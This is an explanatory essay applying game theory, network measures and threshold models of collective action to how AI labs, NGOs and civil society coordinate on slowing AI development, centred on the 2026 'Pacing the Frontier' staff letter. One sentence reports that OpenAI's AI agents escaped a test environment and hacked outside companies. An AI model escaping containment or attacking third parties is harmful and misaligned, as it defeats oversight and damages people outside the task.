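# How networks of AI labs, NGOs and civil society act together on AI safety

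## Organisations, ties and the problem of acting together

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a system pursuing something its developers never intended. The organisations involved range from the companies that build the most capable models to churches and trade unions. Many are linked because staff move between them, one funds another's work, or several sign the same statement. Sociologists call a set of organisations and the links between them a network, and have long studied how the pattern of links affects what the members can do together. This matters in practice for AI because many proposed measures, from common safety tests to slower development, work only if several organisations adopt them at the same time.

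### Organisations and ties

In this field, a lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), test these models. Research institutes such as the French Center for AI Safety study the risks and publish on them, while advocacy organisations such as the Future of Life Institute try to change what labs and governments do. The Future of Life Institute publishes grades for labs. In its summer 2025 grades, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), no lab scored above a D for its planning against threats to humanity's survival.

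Many of the nonprofits depend on grants, and Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is among the largest funders. Unions such as the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, and faith groups such as the Catholic Church bring large memberships and moral standing more than technical skill. Together with the NGOs, they make up civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business. Some governments also run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models.

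The field is less neatly divided than these categories suggest. Bernholz and Blake's *AI Civil Society Database*, a Stanford project that began in 2023, started from the hypothesis that a small group of well-connected people is behind hundreds of new organisations for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI, with founders, funders and employees in common. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a count of organisations overstates the number of independent voices.

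A tie is a lasting link between two organisations, and different kinds of tie carry different things. A researcher who leaves a lab for an evaluator brings know-how and a sense of whom at the lab to believe. Joint research also carries information, but only about the subject being studied. A grant carries money and gives the funder the power to sanction the recipient by declining to renew it. A contract or standing arrangement can provide access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would follow.

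The signatories of a shared statement mainly lend one another their reputations. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to a count reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of staff at Google and its lab DeepMind.

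The sociologist Roger Gould argued in a chapter of Diani and McAdam's collection *Social Movements and Networks* (2003) that not every tie can be used to pressure someone into joining collective action. Somebody who threatens to end a friendship unless the friend joins in has more or less ended it by making the threat, so the friendship cannot be the incentive. Gould thought that joint action instead adds a further dimension to the friendship. An evaluator seems to be in a similar position with a lab. It can threaten to stop working with the lab, but doing so would end the access that made it useful. A funder can apply pressure more easily, because the grantee usually needs the money more than the funder needs the grantee.

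### Free riding and assurance

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used ordinary product safety to explain why each lab cannot simply look after the safety of its own models. Buyers who can judge a product's risks will pay more for a safer one, and courts and regulators punish the maker of a dangerous one. Askell and her colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI, because customers can hardly assess a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

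Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose one lab cuts its safety testing to release sooner. Its rivals fall behind, so they cut testing too. The labs end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. Drug companies are in just as much of a hurry but mostly avoid this, which Askell and colleagues attribute to regulation, liability and market forces that raise the minimum safety standard for all of them.

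Labs also depend more directly on one another's spending. Grey and Segerie point out that when a lab's competitors improve their security, the lab benefits even if it spent nothing itself, because the whole field has fewer weaknesses. It therefore has a reason to free ride by letting competitors pay. They also describe a case in which a lab's own spending achieves little, because strong safeguards at one company protect hardly anyone if a competitor releases a vulnerable system that criminals can use instead. The two cases look similar, but in game theory they are quite different games.

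The first problem is free riding, illustrated here with invented numbers. If one of two labs pays 3 for a safety programme, each lab gains 2. Lab A's result comes first in each cell.

| | Lab B pays | Lab B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pays** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Lab A does not pay** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B pays, A gets 1 by paying and 2 by not paying. If B does not pay, A gets −1 by paying and 0 by not paying. A therefore does better by not paying, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither pays and both get 0, when they could have had 1 each if both had paid.

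In the next case, the cost is still 3 and only the way the two programmes combine changes. A programme at one lab alone achieves nothing, because the other lab's system remains open to misuse. Programmes at both labs are worth 4 to each lab, as before.

| | Lab B pays | Lab B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pays** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **Lab A does not pay** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A now does better to pay too (1 against 0). If B does not pay, A does better not to. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, both labs paying and neither paying, because in each case neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Which one the labs reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will pay with probability *p*, paying is worth 4*p* − 3 to A on average, so A pays when *p* is above three quarters. If the benefit rises from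 4 to 9, the threshold drops to one third. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes this point about states. The more both sides stand to gain from restraint, the less certain each has to be that the other will comply, so checks on compliance can be imperfect and still work.

In the free-riding table, no value of *p* makes cooperation the better choice, because a lab gains by exploiting its rival even when it is certain the rival will cooperate. Either someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines or liability, or the two labs must meet often enough for retaliation to hurt. In the assurance table, trustworthy information can be enough. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold. They also list what favours cooperation in general: trust, larger gains when both cooperate,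 a smaller loss for a party that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for the one that exploits it, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates.

### Which game the labs are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) justifies the label by saying that a lab that slows alone risks defeat. But that is true in both tables, where the sole contributor gets −1 or −3. The tables differ in how a lab would act if it were sure its rival would slow down.

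Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that a lab would press on with AI development because defecting benefits it whatever others do. He argues that repeated interaction doesn't solve this problem, because that would require patient players, an indefinite future and actions that everyone can observe. Katzke and Futerman take the opposite view, but about governments that put survival first. Their argument may not apply to labs, which answer to investors.

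*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more useful here because it models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capabilities, from not at all to full speed, while safety improves at a steady rate slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good, and the larger the gap, the higher that risk can be. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, as in the assurance table. When the risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. At the lowest risks, the firms earn more by racing than by both holding back, so they have no cooperation problem between themselves. Their racing may still be a problem for everyone else, because the model leaves out harm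 to anyone but the firms. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, since a firm that cheats then builds a bigger lead before the other can respond.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some weak experimental evidence. It analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player took either a safe step or an unsafe one, which moved the player 50 per cent further but added to that player's own risk of a setback. The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their risk preferences did not predict their choices. But players were more likely to take an unsafe step if their opponent had taken one in the previous round. This is consistent with an assurance game and also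 with retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The finding also comes from an exploratory analysis, and one player's unsafe steps could not cause a setback for the other.

The labs' public statements are limited evidence of whether they would slow down if their rivals did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. Labs in an assurance game would say this, but so would a free rider, which gains most when its rival believes it and slows down. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar accusation from the New York legislator Alex Bores, who said that technology companies have long paid lobbyists and trade associations to work against their public message. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several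 states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require. Even if two American labs trusted each other completely, they would still have to consider what others would do. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on the ground that China would not join one.

The assurance game fairly describes labs whose leaders believe the danger to their own companies is substantial and can see what their rivals are doing. If either condition fails, the free-riding table is probably more accurate, and goodwill will not be enough to make them cooperate.

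### Measuring a network

A lab learns what its rivals are doing through former colleagues, evaluators and common bodies, and uses this information to estimate *p*. What it learns depends on who in the network has ties to whom.

A small network might consist of six organisations: two labs, an evaluator, a campaigning NGO, a union and a church. The labs belong to the same industry body, and each has a contract with the evaluator. That makes three ties. The NGO, the union and the church all work with one another, which makes three more. The evaluator and the NGO run a research project together, and this seventh tie connects the two groups. Drawn as a diagram, the network is two triangles joined by a line.

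Density is the number of ties present divided by the number possible. Six organisations form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so the density here is 7/15, or 0.47.

Centralisation is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of the ties. The usual index, which the sociologist Linton Freeman proposed in the 1970s, adds up how many fewer ties each organisation has than the best-connected one, then divides by the largest total possible in a network of that size. The evaluator and the NGO have three ties each and the other four organisations have two each, so the differences add up to 4. The largest possible total for six organisations is 20, so the index is 0.2.

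A broker connects groups that otherwise have few ties. The two brokers here are the evaluator and the NGO. For each of them, the other five organisations form ten pairs, and in six of those pairs the two organisations can reach each other only through that broker.

Homophily is the tendency of ties to form between similar actors. If the six organisations are divided into technical ones (the labs and the evaluator) and public ones (the rest), six of the seven ties, or 86 per cent, connect organisations of the same kind. If ties were placed at random, 40 per cent would do so on average, since 6 of the 15 possible pairs are of the same kind.

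The same six organisations could instead form a star, with the evaluator tied to each of the other five and no ties among those five.

| | Two linked triangles | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 7 | 5 |
| Density | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Centralisation | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pairs that depend on the evaluator | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ties within a category | 86% | 40% |
| Longest route between two organisations | 3 steps | 2 steps |

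The star has fewer ties, yet news travels through it faster, and its structure doesn't favour contact between similar organisations. But neither lab can check what the evaluator says with anyone else. The star also makes one organisation both leader and broker, though different organisations can hold these roles. In another chapter of Diani and McAdam, Mario Diani measured the ties among environmental groups in Milan and found that leadership was associated with resources and a central position, while brokerage was related to creating neutral ground.

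All these figures depend on what counts as a tie. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier". If a common statement counts as a tie, these four labs have all six possible ties, giving a density of 1. If only contracts that allow one lab to inspect another count, the density could well be zero.

### Networks, coalitions, movements and associations

A network exists whether or not anyone intends to use it. The six organisations above form one even if the church has never heard of the labs. Organisations form a coalition deliberately, pooling effort for a stated aim while remaining separate, as the NGO, the union and the evaluator might do to press for a law on reporting AI accidents. A movement is looser and usually larger. It includes individuals as well as organisations, and a shared sense of belonging to one cause holds it together through many campaigns,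 often without a membership list.

An industry association is a formal body whose members, companies from one trade, pay dues for services and representation. Unlike a movement, it can discourage free riding by reserving some benefits for members who pay. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, is one example. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, might be another. Because the members are competitors, joint decisions about what to build, or how fast, can raise antitrust problems, which a coalition of churches and unions seldom faces.

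"Pacing the Frontier" is closest to a coalition, but it does not fit neatly anywhere in this scheme. Individuals signed it, OpenAI helped shape its wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. It also asks a government to do the coordinating.

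## Joining when others join: thresholds and political participation

In a two-player assurance game, each lab has to guess what the other will do. In a larger group, an organisation can often see how many others have already joined and only has to decide whether that is enough. Sociologists and political scientists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mostly among individuals such as strikers, protesters and voters. Their models describe the people who work at AI labs better than the labs themselves.

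### Ten organisations and a pledge

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group they must see join before they join too. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, in which each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the idea to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others choose. He expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because striking with only a few others is riskier for people whose jobs are insecure.

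Suppose ten organisations are deciding whether to sign a safety pledge, and their thresholds run from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of ten. An advocacy group with a threshold of 0 signs whatever the others do. One organisation in ten has then signed, which is enough for a research institute with a threshold of 10 per cent to sign too. With two signatures, the organisation at 20 per cent joins, and so on until a lab with a threshold of 90 per cent signs.

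Now suppose the institute's board wants to see two signatures instead of one, which raises its threshold to 20 per cent. The advocacy group signs as before, but nobody has a threshold of 10 per cent any more. The pledge therefore ends with a single signature, even though the average threshold has risen only from 45 to 46 per cent. *Social Networks and Collective Action*, by the political scientist David Siegel (2009), uses a similar example of ten people to make a point that Granovetter made with a hundred.

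Suppose *F*(*x*) is the share of the group with thresholds at or below *x*, and *r* is the share that has joined so far. In the next round the share that has joined becomes *F*(*r*), and joining stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original group, *F*(0) is 0.1, *F*(0.1) is 0.2, and the share keeps rising until it reaches 1. In the altered group, *F*(0) and *F*(0.1) are both 0.1, so joining stops at 0.1.

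Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one of his two nearly identical crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens. A journalist covering the two pledges might likewise write that the field had embraced the first and rejected the second, although nine of the ten organisations felt the same about both. A failed pledge is therefore poor evidence that organisations did not want it.

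It may also be easy to rescue. In the altered group, two organisations have thresholds of 20 per cent. If they agree to sign together, each can count two others, the advocacy group and its partner. That makes three signatures, and the other seven organisations follow one by one.

### Influence from contacts

Granovetter's rioters can see the whole square. Organisations mostly watch the ones they deal with, and Siegel built his model around this. He divided each actor's reasons for taking part into two numbers. Internal motivation, *b*, covers every reason that does not depend on what others do, such as conviction or the cost in staff time. External motivation, *c*, depends on the actor's contacts:

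*c* = −(1 − share of contacts taking part)

The actor takes part when *b* + *c* is greater than zero. If none of its contacts has joined, *c* is −1, and only an actor with *b* above 1 will take part. Siegel calls such people rabble-rousers. Once half the contacts have joined, *c* is −0.5 and *b* need only be above 0.5. Once all of them have joined, any positive *b* is enough. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, the model becomes Granovetter's, with a threshold of 1 − *b*.

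The two linked triangles from the previous section are small enough to work through by hand. One connects the two labs and the evaluator, the other connects the union, the church and the NGO, and the only link between them is the tie from the evaluator to the NGO. Suppose the union has a *b* of 1.1 and the other five have 0.7. The union joins at once. Half of the church's contacts now take part, so its total is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and it joins. A third of the NGO's contacts take part, so its total is 0.7 − 0.67 = 0.03, which is just enough for it to join. The evaluator then also has a third of its contacts taking part, so it joins, and the labs join after it.

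If the other five have a *b* of 0.6 instead, the church still joins, and the NGO follows once two of its three contacts have joined. But the evaluator's total is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so it does not join, and the movement stops at the link between the triangles with three members.

In the star, the union can influence only the evaluator at the centre. The evaluator's *c* is −0.8 when one of its five contacts takes part, and a *b* of 0.6 or 0.7 is too small to outweigh that. The outcome is different if the evaluator itself has the *b* of 1.1, because it is the only contact of each of the other five.

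| Who starts | *b* of the other five | Members, two linked triangles | Members, star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.7 | 6 | 1 |
| Union | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluator | 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluator | 0.6 | 3 | 6 |

Siegel also calculated participation in very large populations, where it is as sensitive to small differences as the pledge is. He kept average internal motivation at 0.6 and changed only how much it varied from person to person. With a standard deviation of 0.23, 4 per cent of people would act if they had no contacts, and 9 per cent would act if everyone were in contact with everyone else. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the share rose from 5 per cent to 99 per cent. A survey of how worried lab employees are on average would therefore be a poor guide to how many would act.

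Siegel simulated populations of 1,000 on four kinds of network to see how a network's shape affects participation. The simulations mainly used a middling level of motivation, at which participation in a fully connected population averaged 64 per cent.

His small-world network resembles a modern city, where people's circles overlap heavily and a few ties reach outside them. The overlap protects small groups in which one enthusiast makes up a large part of everyone's contacts, and the outside ties let participation spread from there. In a village network, the groups are tight cliques with few ties between them. Most people can be active in one village and almost nobody in the next, and total participation depends more on the ties between villages than on the size of the villages.

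In an opinion-leader network, a few people have very many contacts and everyone else has few. Participation depends mostly on whether the leaders agree. When they were all keen, nearly everyone took part, and when they were all reluctant, hardly anyone did. When some were keen and others not, participation was often lower than in villages with no ties between them. The last type, the hierarchy, is arranged like a company chart, with each person linked to one superior and several subordinates. Here too, the people at the top usually get their way if they agree. But if people at the bottom are keen and have enough ties among themselves, they can sometimes spread participation even when those at the top are reluctant. People at the bottom can also suppress a movement that only those at the top want.

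AI safety appears to contain more than one of these network types. From the outside, the research institutes and campaign groups look somewhat like villages, while each lab's internal network looks like a hierarchy. Siegel's results offer little evidence about a network that mixes the types.

### How the first few start

These cascades all begin with somebody who would act alone, but often there is no such person. *Homophily, networks, and critical mass* (Centola, 2013) calls this the start-up problem and proposes a solution. In its model, 1,000 actors would each contribute to a shared benefit if enough others did, although nobody wants to be first. They can form small coalitions that act only if every member agrees.

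An actor that would give up more than it gained by contributing alone may find it worthwhile to contribute as one of eight, because its agreement also secures seven other contributions. The critical mass is the smallest number *n* for which at least *n* actors would rather act together than leave it to the rest of the coalition. In Centola's main example, *n* is eight. Ten of the 1,000 actors were willing to take part if seven others did, and once eight of them had found one another, their contributions made it worthwhile for others to join.

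The size of the critical mass depends heavily on whether each person's benefit shrinks as more people share it. If it shrinks in full proportion, as the value of a raffle ticket does when more people buy one, Centola's critical mass is half of a large population. At the next two steps of his scale, where sharing reduces the benefit a little less, it falls to 19 per cent and then 7 per cent. Halfway along the scale, 8 to 25 people are enough to mobilise 20,000.

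Each person benefits just as much from a lower risk of an AI disaster however many others share the benefit, so on these figures the critical mass for AI safety should be tiny. But Centola's actors all contribute equal amounts and are interchangeable, whereas eight NGOs cannot replace one missing lab. He also notes that a prisoner's dilemma has no critical mass, so if labs are free riders, no number of early signatures will lead them to join.

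Willing actors also have to find each other. In Centola's simulations, more homophily always helped a movement start, because it put the few willing people in contact. He saw a real example of this effect in Opp and Gern's study of the East German protests of 1989. Many citizens wanted to protest but faced serious personal risks if they did, and Opp and Gern concluded that groups of friends, colleagues and neighbours who trusted one another had made the first moves possible. Centola's result disagreed with earlier modellers, who had found that too much homophily confines a movement to one part of a network.

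### Evidence from real participants

In one of the best-known studies, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared volunteers who took part in Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to help Black residents of Mississippi register to vote, with those who withdrew. Siegel reports that those who went were much more likely to have ties to other volunteers, especially strong ties. Both groups had wanted to go, so general sympathy for the cause cannot explain the difference. However, the most committed applicants may already have had more activist friends.

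Passy and Giugni (2001), in *Social Networks and Individual Perceptions*, asked why some members of a movement do more than others. They sent a questionnaire to 1,200 randomly chosen members of the Bern Declaration, a Swiss organisation that campaigns on relations between rich and poor countries, and 646 replied. Of those who replied, about 74 per cent only gave money, 18 per cent helped now and then, and 8 per cent were regular activists.

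Passy and Giugni found that social ties accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in how much people participated, and perceptions, such as whether people thought their own effort mattered, for another 11 per cent. Age, education, class and values explained 6 per cent on their own, and almost nothing once the other factors were added. The split between ties and perceptions is less firm than these figures suggest, because Passy and Giugni entered ties into the calculation first, so any effect the two shared was attributed to ties. If ties shape perceptions, as their theory holds, that shared effect would be large.

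Members recruited by a regular activist did noticeably more, but recruitment by a less active member made no difference. Recruitment by a close friend increased participation somewhat, while recruitment by relatives or acquaintances did not. Free time led people to do more only if they also believed their involvement would count. Members who thought the organisation was effective did slightly less, if anything. This is consistent with free riding, although Passy and Giugni suspected a quirk of the data, because most respondents rated the organisation highly.

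Siegel cites Lake and Huckfeldt (1998) and McClurg (2003), among others, for the finding that the size of a person's network also affects how likely they are to take part in everyday politics. Experiments have made it less likely that networks appear to influence participation only because active people choose active friends. Siegel objects that these are average effects, which cannot show whether someone with many contacts in one closed clique is more likely to act than someone with fewer contacts in several different circles. In his model, how a person's contacts are arranged can matter more than how many there are.

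### Failures that leave no trace

Siegel also warned of selection bias, which arises when researchers generalize from cases that differ from the ones they left out. Movements that fail quickly seldom attract attention, so most of the movements researchers study had plenty of enthusiasts from the start. In his simulations, ties reliably help such movements but can hold back those with few enthusiasts, so a researcher who looked only at successes would conclude that ties always help.

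This problem affects the studies above to different degrees. Passy and Giugni surveyed members, so they can explain why some members do more than others but not why most Swiss people never joined. McAdam's comparison is less affected because it includes people who dropped out, but it still leaves out people who never considered going.

The public record of petitions and open letters on AI overrepresents efforts that gained support. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures on its October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. Kim's petition *PLEASE Regulate AI!*, which asked the US Congress to regulate AI and slow it down, shows 27 signatures on its page. That petition is at least public. If somebody at a lab sounds out 30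 colleagues about a joint letter, finds four willing and drops the idea, researchers may find no trace of it. Researchers who see only the successful letters will then overestimate how willing lab employees are to speak up.

### The staff statement of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" is the clearest case so far of people at competing labs acting together. On 28 July 2026, the day it appeared, SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, from the four largest American labs and smaller ones such as Thinking Machines. The total was 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. By 6 October it had reached only 1,386, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026).

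More than four fifths of the October total had signed by the end of the first day, and only 62 people joined in the last nine weeks, which does not look like strangers gradually following one another's public example. If there was a cascade, most of it happened in private beforehand or within hours of publication. Private recruitment, in which a group finds its willing members first and then appears all at once, would fit Centola's account better than Granovetter's. Altman's remark, reported by Axios, that OpenAI had helped shape the wording adds some support, since it implies discussions before publication.

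Another explanation is that signatories reacted to the same news without influencing each other. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, one of them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. News like that could raise everyone's internal motivation (*b*) at once. Siegel's model rules this out because it assumes *b* stays constant while people influence each other. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the breach appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

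Signatories mostly explain their decision by pointing to the risk itself. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026), a senior engineer at Google, wrote that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement. He mentioned knowing some of the other signatories and believing them to be sincere, but he did so to answer suspicions about their motives, and he did not describe any pressure to sign. However, people rarely say they signed because their friends did, so explanations like his probably understate social influence.

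The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first evening, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anonymity makes signing safer for people who fear for their jobs or reputations. An anonymous signature still adds to the total, but it is less useful for persuading others because colleagues cannot tell that someone they know has signed.

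Leaders seem to have mattered, though less than Siegel's model would suggest. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, as did almost 10 per cent of its staff. At Google and DeepMind, about 2 per cent of staff signed, and the most senior names thezvi picked out were a chief strategy officer and a vice-president for safety. The gap may instead exist because Anthropic hires more people who worry about AI risk. In Siegel's simulations, a united leadership brought in nearly everyone, but nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign. Many of them may never have been asked, since thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

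The wording probably lowered thresholds further. As thezvi noted, the drafters asked for tools to slow development later, not for a slowdown now, and they did not spell out the most extreme dangers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that some readers could take a phrase such as "address emerging risks" to mean today's security lapses, while others could take it to mean the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right. Vague wording brings in more signatories, but it makes their number weaker evidence of what they agree on.

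Signing also has different thresholds from slowing down. More than a thousand people were willing to sign, yet the text refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In Granovetter's terms, the signatories were saying that no lab has a threshold of zero for slowing down. For individuals, resigning is a far bigger step than signing. In September Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed, was leaving Anthropic, but we can infer little from the size of the petition about how many others would go that far.

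### Team Human and street protest

Team Human, a campaign that began on 3 October 2026, appealed to the general public. Its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the campaign, said that online video creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers had joined, and that several had asked their audiences to sign. It planned to deliver the signatures to legislators. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober, with 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with nearly 26 million.

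This is close to an opinion-leader network in which all the leaders agree, the arrangement that produced the most participation in Siegel's simulations. There are two reasons to expect less participation here. In Siegel's model, people with ties influence each other, while Rober doesn't know who most of his viewers are. Viewers also have other contacts. If Rober were a viewer's only contact, his signing would raise the share of that viewer's contacts taking part from 0 to 100 per cent. For a viewer who also has 19 friends and relatives, none of whom has signed, the share rises only to 5 per cent. That leaves *c* at −0.95, so the viewer will sign only if already almost willing to do so alone.

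Diario TI points out that the 300 million subscriptions can't be counted as separate people or as signatures. Testing the model would require knowing how many viewers saw the appeal and how many signed. The creators gave different reasons for taking part. One wanted to protect the environment, another was worried about misinformation, and a third cited the July breach. Granovetter expected such differences, since two people can have the same threshold without sharing a political outlook. A threshold only marks the point where the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks.

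Street protest is the case most like Granovetter's original example, a riot. PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations against the race to build more powerful AI, and members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. At a blockade, as in a riot, a larger crowd may lower each person's risk of arrest. A lawful march carries less risk, but a small turnout can still be discouraging.

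A protest is harder to start than a petition because participation does not accumulate. A petition with 40 signatures still has them next week, when someone with a threshold of 40 comes across it. Someone who will march only in a crowd of 500 goes home if only 40 people are there, and the next march starts from zero. Organisers therefore need people who will commit to turning up at the same time. The studies of Freedom Summer and the Bern Declaration suggest that the way to get them is through personal recruitment by friends and committed activists. If the same holds for AI, a campaign built on a video audience should be better at collecting signatures than at getting people to march.

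### Boards and lawyers

The models above were made for individuals, but an organisation's decision results from many people influencing one another, which affects the mathematics. Staff press executives, executives consult lawyers, and a board may make the final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" as companies after their employees had signed it as individuals. A company's threshold may therefore fall because its own staff have changed position, even if its rivals have not. Siegel's hierarchies are the best guide here, and in them a well-connected lower level can sometimes prevail.

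Granovetter's rioter can only join the riot or stay out, but organisations can also bargain over what they are joining. A lab can ask for a weaker clause, as OpenAI's part in the wording of the staff statement illustrates. A lab with a very high threshold for one text may have a low threshold for another, so a long list of organisations may mean only that the drafters removed whatever anyone objected to.

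For a lab that is thinking of slowing down, 50 NGOs in favour matter less than one rival that refuses, but Siegel's formula gives every contact the same weight. Suppose four labs will each slow down only if the other three do. Each has a threshold of 75 per cent, so none will start, however much all four want to slow. Persuading one lab at a time will not help, because three would have to move before any lab's threshold was met. In Centola's terms, the critical mass is four out of four, and the labs have to act at the same moment. Experts Nolan consulted said similarly that labs want a neutral, government-backed system that holds every company to the same rules at once and verifies that the slowdown is real.

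Antitrust law can make joining less attractive to competitors as others join, at least over some range of participation, whereas Granovetter and Siegel both assume that it becomes more attractive. A lab that slows down alone raises no antitrust question, but an agreement among all the leading labs to slow down might. The legal risk of joining may therefore be highest just when enough rivals have joined to make it commercially safe. In a comment that thezvi reprinted, Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI and signed the statement, listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

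The threshold models are still a reasonable guide to how NGOs, unions and research institutes decide whether to sign a public statement. Signing takes little effort, many similar organisations face the same choice, and each can see who has already signed. Labs deciding whether to slow down, by contrast, are few, watch particular rivals and may face legal limits on acting together. The staff statement avoided these difficulties for the time being by asking the government to help build the means of slowing down, because this didn't require any lab to move first or competitors to make an agreement with each other.

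## Density: when more ties help and when they do not

Siegel found that extra ties sometimes lower participation, even though organisations in a threshold model influence one another only through their ties. Other researchers have examined whether denser networks help, using mathematical models, online games and a survey of organisations that manage American estuaries. None of them studied AI, so applying their results to labs and NGOs is inference.

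### The case for density

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations with ties to one another can find out what the others intend.
2. An organisation that knows others will join takes less risk by joining.
3. Organisations can use their ties to punish anyone who breaks an agreement.
4. Therefore, the more ties a group of organisations has, the more its members will act together.

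Scholz, Berardo and Kile, in *Do Networks Solve Collective Action Problems?* (2008), describe how four organisations that all know one another could hold one another to their promises. Before two of them sign a contract, the remaining two can tell each one whether its prospective partner keeps its promises. If a partner later does less than its share, they can report it and may stop dealing with it themselves.

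The claim that ties reveal intentions depends on partners being able to learn about each other easily. *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which people could make and break links with partners. Participants cooperated almost fully when they could see a potential partner's past behaviour for free. They cooperated less when seeing it cost about half of what they stood to gain from a cooperative partner, and less still when it cost nearly all of that gain. Likewise, an evaluator may have a contract with a lab for years but learn little if every inspection takes months to negotiate.

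Good information can also travel through a sparse network. In Harrell and Wolff's (2023) *Information-sharing and cooperation in networked collective action groups*, people contributed more when they could pass on what they knew about their contacts' contributions. In a second experiment, with 165 participants, showing everyone what all the others contributed did not raise contributions significantly further.

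Some evidence suggests that knowledge makes joining safer. In *Strategic formation of collaborative networks*, Solimine and Boosey (2021) had players choose both their partners and how much to contribute, and groups did far better when players had detailed information about how much others shared. But information reassures people only if it shows that others are likely to contribute. In the assurance game with a threshold of three quarters, a lab that puts the chance of its rival contributing at 80 per cent will contribute, but it will stop if a new tie shows that the true chance is 50 per cent. In the free-riding game, a lab has no reason to contribute even if it learns that its rival will.

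A lab that cuts off a rival for breaking an agreement bears the burden of punishing it, while all the other labs benefit. Each lab therefore has a reason to free ride on enforcement, as well as on the agreement itself, by leaving the punishment to others.

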